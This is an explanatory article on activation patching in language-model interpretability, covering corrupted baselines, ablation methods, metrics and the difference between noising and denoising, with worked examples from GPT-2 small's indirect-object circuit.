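# Negative controls and corrupted baselines in activation patching, and how prompt wording can distort findings about layers

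## What activation patching measures and why it needs controls

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a language model contribute to a particular output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and writes them into the same place during a run on a different prompt. If the output moves towards the model's output for the first prompt, the overwritten part presumably carried relevant information. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, and is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation.

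Activation patching is now a standard tool, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes, but its results depend on which two prompts the researcher compares. Two prompts meant to differ in one property, such as whether a request is harmful, usually also differ in vocabulary, length and layout, and a patch copies all of these differences together.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

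Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing of its own.

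Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token's stream to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

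### Three runs and one number

The usual teaching example is indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary", because John is the one giving. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, on over 100,000 such sentences. It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them.

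Patching needs a second sentence with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right continuation becomes "John". The original sentence is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. The procedure then takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
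2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved clean one. Everything downstream of that place runs as usual.

To measure how far the patch brought the clean answer back, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. Suppose some head raises the logits of all first names whenever a name is due. It matters for the sentence, but it has no part in choosing between Mary and John, and the subtraction cancels it. Researchers then put the result on a common scale:

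normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in that run. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result in full. With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit for Mary | Logit for John | Logit difference | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 13 | 15 | −2 | 0 |
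| Patched at layer 8, last token | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Patched at layer 2, last token | 13 | 14.9 | −1.9 | 0.02 |
| Patched so that the model breaks | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.4 |

The clean and corrupted runs are five points apart, and the patch at layer 8 closes three of them, so its effect is 0.6. In the bottom row, the patch removes the model's preference without transferring any information about Mary. The effect is still 0.4 because the corrupted run started at −2, and moving the logit difference to zero closes two of the five points. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this false positive and advise checking each answer's score separately. Here Mary's score fell, whereas transferring information about Mary should have raised it.

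Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a patched run can score above the clean run or below the corrupted one, so the ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The ratio also becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

Each patch tests one layer at one token position, so to search a whole model, researchers repeat the patched run for every layer and position and plot the effects as a heatmap of layers against tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, applies the same formula this way. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the example sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma as one, so a sweep over the residual stream takes 12 × 14 = 168 patched runs.

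Many of those cells have values that can be worked out before running the experiment. The clean and corrupted prompts first differ at the tenth token, and in GPT-2 the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The activations at the first nine positions are therefore the same in both runs, so 108 of the 168 cells must be zero. The final position after the last layer must score 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. The other cells show the effect starting at the changed name in the early layers and shifting to the last token at some depth. A researcher is likely to report that depth as a finding about a layer.

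A strong effect from patching the residual stream at layer 8 may come from earlier layers, because the patch also carries over what they wrote to the stream. Patching the output of a single head or MLP narrows down the source. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream and then moving to smaller components.

### The heads behind the example

Wang and colleagues followed the indirect-object task down to individual attention heads. They found a circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour. It has 26 heads of seven types, and on its own it reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference, which averages 3.56. In the order in which information flows, roughly, the types are:

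- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry the signal to the last token, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
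- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name that they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are out of action.

Later researchers, including Zhang and Nanda, have used this circuit as an approximate answer key. They try a patching method on GPT-2 small and check which of the known heads it identifies.

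### Denoising and noising

The three runs described above put clean activations into a corrupted run. This is denoising, and it tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the clean ones were necessary. (The corrupted baseline, the state with which a component is compared, can also be zeros, an average or random noise, and the choice affects the result.)

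Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising can identify different components. They imagine a component C that takes input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising either A or B breaks the output. If either input is enough, denoising A or B restores the output, while noising just one of them does no harm. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that the model uses.

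GPT-2 small showed a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. That number alone would suggest that the heads that normally copy the answer are almost irrelevant.

### Probes

Unlike patching, probing leaves the model's computation unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the prompt from the activations at some layer. It can be a single direction, such as the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation over prompts that have the property minus the average over prompts that lack it. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction.

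An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about the property, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses that information. They also describe a way to combine probing with patching, in which the researcher copies only the part of an activation along the probe's direction from one run into another. If the output changes accordingly, the model uses whatever lies along that direction.

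The difference in means can reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts besides the property being studied. If the prompts with the property are also longer, the difference will point partly towards length, and the patch will transfer information about length along with the property.

### Confounds and controls

In that example, length is a confound, a factor that varies with the property under study and could produce the result by itself. Epidemiologists often face the same problem and have a well-developed way to check for it.

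Suppose elderly people who had a flu vaccine die less often over the winter than those who did not. The vaccine may have protected them, but fitter people may also be more likely to get vaccinated. A researcher can repeat the comparison with hospital admissions for injuries, which frailty makes more likely but a flu vaccine cannot prevent. If the vaccinated group also has fewer injuries, fitness probably explains part of the difference in deaths.

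Injuries serve here as a negative control, a condition in which the hypothesis predicts no effect, so any effect found points to another cause. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, trace the term's popularity in epidemiology to Marc Lipsitch and colleagues, who took the idea from laboratory experiments that leave out a key ingredient. Bots, Schultze and colleagues define a valid negative control as one that has no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study and is open to the same biases. The second requirement is easy to forget. A rare hereditary disease is unrelated to flu vaccination, but it is also unrelated to fitness, so the researcher would learn very little from equal rates in both groups. *Negative controls*, a paper on the concept and its caveats, observes that a null result can also mislead when two opposing biases cancel out.

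A positive control is a condition with a known effect, used to check that the method can detect it. Without one, a flat heatmap could mean either that no layer matters or that the experiment could not have detected a layer that does. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter on observational health research, treats both negative and positive controls as questions with known answers.

Patching has simple positive and negative controls. In the positive control, restoring the embedding of the changed name turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so the patching effect must be exactly 1. For the negative control, the experiments in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) confirm that patching nothing exactly reproduces the unpatched probability. These checks are useful mainly for catching bugs and don't help explain what a successful patch means.

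### From a restored output to a claim about a layer

*Semantic Gravity Wells* also states the inference in its simple form, that a component is causally involved if replacing its activation changes the behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, presenting patching as a route to "definitive causal claims" and treating an effect near 1 as a sign that the component is a sufficient causal mediator for the information under study.

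The claim of involvement is sound as far as it goes, since the researcher intervened and the output changed. A localisation claim contains more than that. It names a layer and a property. To get from "patching layer L restored the output" to "layer L carries property P", one needs three further premises:

1. The patch acted through its content.
2. The two prompts differ only in P.
3. Layer L does not stand out merely by chance.

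The broken model in the table shows how a patch can score even when its content doesn't matter. Any foreign vector might disturb the corrupted run enough to weaken the wrong answer. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) proves that recovery from a clean source cannot, by itself, establish that the clean content did more than a random source would have. The prompt whose activations the researcher copies is called the donor. The natural control is to use a different donor, with unrelated or scrambled content, and patch its activations into the same place.

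Researchers have to examine the prompts themselves to tell whether they differ only in P. Heimersheim and Nanda write that a positive result concerns "the difference between the clean and corrupt prompt". For their example prompt, "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian version locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. Even the one-word swap in the John and Mary sentence changes both the name of the indirect object and its position. Harmfulness is much harder to isolate, because researchers can seldom add or remove it by changing one word. They instead write two sets of prompts, which also differ in topic and style. Controlling for this requires more prompts that vary the wording while keeping the property the same, or vary the property without changing the wording.

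A sweep over many components always produces a largest effect, even if only by chance. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were just normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would still pass that test. Noise is unlikely to explain their own results, since every head they detected belongs to the published circuit, but someone studying a new property has no such circuit to check against. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random components of matched size. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a design that combines this comparison with a control on content. The real patch has to outperform both a patch from a donor with different tokens and a patch of a random set of heads from outside the circuit.

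*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that part of the effect of patching a layer reflects what the rest of the model is doing at the time. The effect is therefore not a fixed property of the layer, even given the three premises.

Failures of these premises also lead to different mistakes. If the patch merely did damage, or the layer stood out by luck, the researcher had no good reason to pick that layer. If the prompts differ in wording, the layer may carry something that really does change the output, but the researcher has misidentified what it is. Patching random heads will not reveal this error, because the layer's effect is real and will be larger than theirs. Using a donor with scrambled content will not reveal it either, because the wording is part of the content being scrambled.

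## What each kind of corrupted baseline asks

Every patching effect is a difference between two states of a model, so it depends on the baseline the researcher picks as well as on the component. An Alignment Forum post, *how to think about activation patching*, describes a model as a huge collection of circuits, many of which are active on any given input. Some baselines disrupt nearly all of these circuits, while others change the input to one or two and leave the rest working normally.

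A model should complete the earlier example, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". Its activations contain several pieces of information, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence gives a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that overwriting a component with zeros may change the output because the component handles any one of these. A comparison prompt can be more selective, as with the Italian and Louvre versions, which each change just one piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda also compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", which changes only what the model must recall about the landmark. A prompt such as "The Colosseum is so" would instead change whether the sentence gives a location. Patching from it should show where the model represents that a place name comes next.

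Patching misses any component that responds the same way to both prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses those that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, although the model needs them for either answer.

### Overwriting a component's output

The simplest baselines leave the prompt alone. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces the output of one head or MLP with a substitute:

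- Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random from the reference set.

Suppose an attention head writes two numbers to the residual stream. The first is 5 whenever the next token should be a name. The second is +1 if the name should be Mary and −1 if it should be John. In the reference set, the next token should always be a name, and Mary and John are each the correct answer half the time.

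| State of the head | "A name is due" | "Which name" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, answer Mary | 5 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | 5 | +1 or −1, equally often |
| Activation from a prompt with the answer John | 5 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes both numbers. Mean and resample ablation leave the 5 in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these two methods delete only information that varies across the reference set. If the researcher added ordinary sentences to that set in which no name is due, mean ablation would also remove some of the first number. The choice of baseline also changes the size of the effect. If later layers respond in proportion to the second number, patching in the John activation has twice the effect of mean ablation, even though the head does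 the same job in both experiments.

The choice of baseline can even determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are x's. Its weights were compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it works. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Resample ablation of that connection therefore changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information and breaks the calculation, so under that method the connection is part of the circuit. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automated search methods partly failed on this model, but they had searched with resample ablation and scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods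 against the resample-ablation circuit, all three could recover it perfectly.

Zero ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the component's job. If a head always writes a 5, replacing it with a 0 gives later layers an input that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing an irrelevant component can in this way disturb relevant ones in later layers. In its experiments, a cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

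Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm. A substitute deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The John activation in the table does both. Only the deletion shows how much the model relies on the component, so they look for the constant substitute that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

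M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a. L measures the gap between the two, and E averages over prompts. No substitute chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant a*, because the substitute's expected damage is an average over the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. The optimal constant deletes just as much information as any such substitute, so any extra damage must come from spoofing.

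Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, false information accounts for almost nine-tenths of the typical effect of zeroing a component. But the optimal constant is fitted to the task's own prompts, so it can keep the 5 in the example above. Optimal ablation is therefore no better than mean ablation at finding components that do the same thing on every prompt.

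### Changing the prompt

The other baselines corrupt the prompt and let the model compute new activations from it.

Gaussian noising adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as those that spell "Eiffel Tower". The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to study how models recall facts. It removes much of the information about the subject and leaves the other words unchanged. It works on almost any prompt, but the corrupted prompt has no answer of its own, and the result depends on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise the model can still recover the right answer. Despite its name, researchers normally use Gaussian noising for denoising experiments, which put clean activations into the noised run.

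Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal token length, for instance changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". This changes which landmark the prompt names but keeps the sentence structure and the kind of answer. The corrupted prompt is ordinary text with its own answer, "Rome", which the researcher can use to compute the logit difference.

Replacing all three names in the indirect-object sentence is a broader change. "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" might become "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name now occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer. This baseline removes the original names and the repetition, but the model can still tell that a name is due. Heimersheim and Nanda list several narrower changes to the same kind of sentence:

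| Names, in order | What has changed from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, John | Nothing (clean prompt) |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | The names, but not the pattern |
| John, Mary, Mary | Who receives the gift, and that person's position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Who receives the gift, but not the position |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | The names and the repetition |

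They advise using narrow changes to explore what each component does, and broad ones to check a finished circuit.

The published indirect-object circuit's score of 87% depends on the baseline used. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs over prompts with three new names. Miller and colleagues found that the score fell when they resampled from such prompts instead of averaging over them, and also when they overwrote the heads at every token position. The score rose steadily as they added more prompts to the average. When they cut individual connections instead of whole heads, at the positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They point out that Wang and colleagues might have settled on a different circuit using one of these other methods.

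### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the most direct comparison of the two main ways to corrupt a prompt. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, mostly from the GPT-2 family, so the numbers may not carry over to current models.

For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts that have the same length but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They ran GPT-2 XL on a corrupted prompt and restored the clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

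Meng and colleagues used such a peak to argue that the model retrieves facts in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the peak is an illusion. The gap may exist partly because the two baselines remove different information. After a swap, the corrupted run still represents a famous landmark in a city. Noise can remove that information too, which leaves more for the clean MLP outputs to restore.

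They then patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on 500 indirect-object sentences, corrupting only the second "John". They measured the effects with logit difference, probability, and KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. They number layers and heads from 0, so 8.10 is head 10 in layer 8. Both methods identified 5.5, 7.9 and 8.6 as helpful and 10.7 as harmful on all three metrics. The table lists the heads that only some combinations of method and metric detected.

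| Head | Measured effect | Metrics that detected it with token replacement | Metrics that detected it with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 | Helpful | All three | Logit difference |
| 9.9 | Helpful | All three | Logit difference |
| 3.0 | Helpful | None | Logit difference, probability |
| 11.10 | Harmful | Logit difference, KL divergence | All three |
| 0.10 | Harmful | None | Probability, KL divergence |

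The two methods disagree about only one head under the logit difference, the duplicate-token head 3.0. They disagree more under the other metrics. For example, Zhang and Nanda missed the name mover head 9.9 when they used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

Head 0.10, another duplicate-token head, is the exception. It helps the model on clean prompts but appears to harm it under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, and Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

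On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, they kept the same pattern with the two names switched. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Heads that still work properly might also split their attention if they no longer received information about which name to avoid, so the nearly even split does not prove that the heads have stopped working properly.

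Zhang and Nanda got better evidence by restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally supply that clue, and checking whether the name movers recovered. After token replacement, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, a full recovery, and the attention pattern was nearly back to normal. After noise, the difference reached only 0.49 and the attention pattern did not recover. They suspect that other corrupted information was still reaching the name movers in the noise case. A researcher who had only the noise result might conclude that the S-inhibition heads account for half of the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend token replacement wherever possible.

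In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Token replacement changes the 45 to 01. With logit difference as the metric, it identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4. Earlier researchers had found the first four with more elaborate methods. Noise identified only three of the five, and it also marked 0.9 and 8.10 as helpful and three other heads as harmful.

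### Where noise does not sharpen the result, and where replacement does not work

Noise does not always exaggerate peaks. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers produced effects up to four times as concentrated in the MLP layers as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

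Li and Janson found that noise could also make an effect look less localized. Using factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject's embeddings either with noise or by replacing them with an optimal constant. They then restored attention layers at the last token, five at a time. With the optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while recovery under noise never exceeded 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. A heatmap made with noise would have suggested that many layers each contribute a little.

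Token replacement also requires prompts that line up token by token, so that the researcher can copy an activation to the same position in another run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged inputs, therefore patched only replaced or misspelled words, not deleted or inserted ones, and excluded examples in which the number of tokens changed. Li and Janson add that for more general behaviours it may be difficult or impossible to find a suitable partner for each prompt. Even where partners exist, choosing them takes judgement. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback in such cases.

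### Which token to corrupt

With either method, the researcher has to decide which words to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. They then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either with noise or by substituting unrelated names. This time they found all three name movers with five of the six combinations of method and metric, but no S-inhibition heads with any of the six.

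The way the circuit works suggests why. Suppose the corrupted sentence begins "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". Restoring the S-inhibition heads can signal where the name movers should not attend, but "Mary" is no longer in the sentence for them to copy. Restoring a name mover's output supplies "Mary" directly. If the researcher changes only the second "John", both original names are still there, and the model has mainly lost the information about which one to choose, which the S-inhibition heads carry.

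Neither experiment shows that the missing heads are unimportant. A small change to the prompt can leave heads undetected because they carry much the same information in both runs. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise researchers to try corrupting different tokens.

### Probability and harmful heads

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the right name. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run should make the right answer less likely, but after token replacement the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was two standard deviations below the mean effect over all heads, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. A head therefore had to bring the average probability almost to zero to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and was missed.

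With noise, "Mary" still had a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and both heads passed the threshold. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005. They found neither head using probability, but still found both using the logit difference. Logits have no lower limit, so they can show a harmful effect however unlikely the answer already is.

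Probability also distorts the size of helpful effects. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit, which may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. This distortion can change where a behaviour seems to take place. In factual recall experiments, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the metric reversed which position seemed more important.

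They traced some very sharp peaks in the arithmetic experiments to a similar cause. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had used a metric that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. After token replacement, that probability is usually tiny, so dividing by it magnifies the differences between layers.

### Single layers and windows of layers

The peak near layer 16 in GPT-2 XL came from restoring five MLP layers together. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, they found a weak peak or none. To test whether a window's effect is just the sum of its layers' separate effects, they added up the single-layer effects over the same layers (layers 2 to 6, for example, for a window of five centered on layer 4). With noise corruption and probability as the metric, joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks of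 these sums for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. When a researcher restores just one layer, its neighbours keep adding corrupted information to the residual stream, and restoring all of them stops this. The layers may also produce a result together that none of them can produce alone. In both cases the effect belongs to the whole window, so a peak at layer 16 is evidence about roughly layers 14 to 18 and doesn't show that layer 16 matters more than the others. They recommend patching single layers first and patching windows only if the individual effects are small.

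### Activations outside the normal range

A model given activations unlike any it normally produces may respond in ways it otherwise never would. This is Zhang and Nanda's main objection to noise, and it applies to zeros too. Token replacement avoids the problem in the corrupted run, because that run processes ordinary text. But the patched run combines a clean activation in one place with corrupted activations elsewhere, and perhaps no real prompt would produce that combination.

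Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a circle to show how a patch can combine two normal activations into an abnormal one. Suppose a model's normal activations are pairs of numbers that all lie within distance r of some centre. Two of them, measured from the centre, are (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that takes the first number from the first pair and the second number from the second pair produces (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle.

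An abnormal activation is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is misleading if it produces the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which the misleading case occurs. Three units feed into a score, and a positive score means class A. Class A and class B each contain two inputs. The researcher subtracts the average class B input from the average class A input and adds the result to each class B input, to test whether that direction carries the class.

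| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change makes the model classify both class B inputs as class A, as the researcher hoped. But for the first input, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. Someone who looked only at the output would count this as a success.

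Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often real patches succeed in this way. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and closely matched prompts, such as "The king from Paris said that" and its counterpart with a female noun. For each patch that produced the other prompt's answer, they reran the model while keeping the later MLP neurons within their ranges on normal prompts with that answer. If the patch had depended on abnormal activity, much of the model's preference for the answer should have disappeared. They found no such case in any of the models when the patch copied the full residual-stream activation from another prompt.

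As a positive control, they gave the models hidden pathways that only abnormal activations could switch on. The check caught 80% to 94% of the false successes when the pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from normal ones could not replace the check, because false successes on the pronoun task tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine ones did.

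These results support using full patches between closely matched prompts, though the check would have missed most abnormal combinations. Liu and Chen did not test zero ablation or Gaussian noise, where the concern is greater.

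## How the distance between the two prompts changes the measured effect

Another advantage of closely matched prompts is that noising and denoising tend to give similar results. When the prompts differ more, the two methods can rank the same components in very different orders. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, June 2026, revised November) explains why. Its results also give a reason not to choose the closest prompt every time.

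### Four outputs and three effects

The notation comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that goes around it. Here a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, M is the component to patch, and Y is the output, usually the logit difference. There are four outputs to compare:

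- Y(a) is the output of the clean run.
- Y(a′) is the output of the corrupted run.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the output of the corrupted run with M's clean activation (denoising).
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of the clean run with M's corrupted activation (noising).

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction effect (INT) is the gap between them:

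PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Both effects compare a clean M with a corrupted M. They differ only in the prompt the rest of the model is processing, which is corrupted in denoising and clean in noising. The interaction is therefore the extra effect M has when the rest of the model is also clean. Epidemiologists use the same four-term expression, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives as the formula for mediated interaction.

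The table gives three invented cases. The last two are the circuits Heimersheim and Nanda used to show that noising and denoising can find different components.

| Case | Clean | Corrupted | Denoised | Noised | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and the rest reinforce each other | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The output needs both M and another input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
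| Either M or another input is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first case, restoring M in the corrupted run raises the output by 1 point, while corrupting M in the clean run lowers it by 3. Both measurements are correct. Of the 4 points between the clean and corrupted outputs, restoring M alone adds 1, restoring only the rest of the model adds 1, and the remaining 2 appear only when both are clean.

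*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts a medical example of the second case from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so each has zero effect alone even though the treatment works.

A paper that reports "the effect of head 9.9" without giving the direction of patching is ambiguous. Zhang and Nanda patched only clean activations into corrupted runs and left the comparison with the reverse direction to later research.

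### Why the interaction depends on distance

A component adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries everything that earlier layers wrote and, for an attention head, the output of the other heads in its layer. Later layers receive only the sum. Because attention, MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear, the component's contribution to the model's output depends on what else is in the stream. If the model's output were linear in that sum, the component would contribute the same amount whatever else the stream carried.

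Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is a product of three things:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

The vector δ_M is the change in the component's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. The matrix H̄ contains the second derivatives (the curvature) of the model's output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. The corners of the parallelogram are the stream's values in the four runs.

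The first invented case illustrates this with a single number in place of the stream. The component and its bypass each add 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, and the output is the square of their sum. The clean run gives 2² = 4, each patched run gives 1² = 1, and the corrupted run gives 0. The second derivative of a square is always 2, so the interaction is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, as before.

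Now suppose the researcher keeps the clean prompt and chooses corrupted prompts that are closer to it:

| Change in the component and in the bypass | Clean | Either patched run | Corrupted | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.61 | 3.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

When both changes are a tenth as large, the interaction is a hundredth as large, because it depends on their product. The noising and denoising effects shrink much less, so noising gives three times the effect of denoising in the first row but only about 5% more in the last.

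This is why prompts that differ more give less stable rankings. Each head has its own interaction, which may be positive or negative. If the interactions are tiny, noising and denoising rank the heads in nearly the same order. If they are as large as the effects, switching from noising to denoising moves some heads far up the list and others far down.

But a large difference between the prompts doesn't guarantee a large interaction. The interaction is zero if the component's output is the same on both prompts, or if the effects of changing the component and changing the bypass are additive. For a given curvature, the distances set only an upper limit on the size of the interaction.

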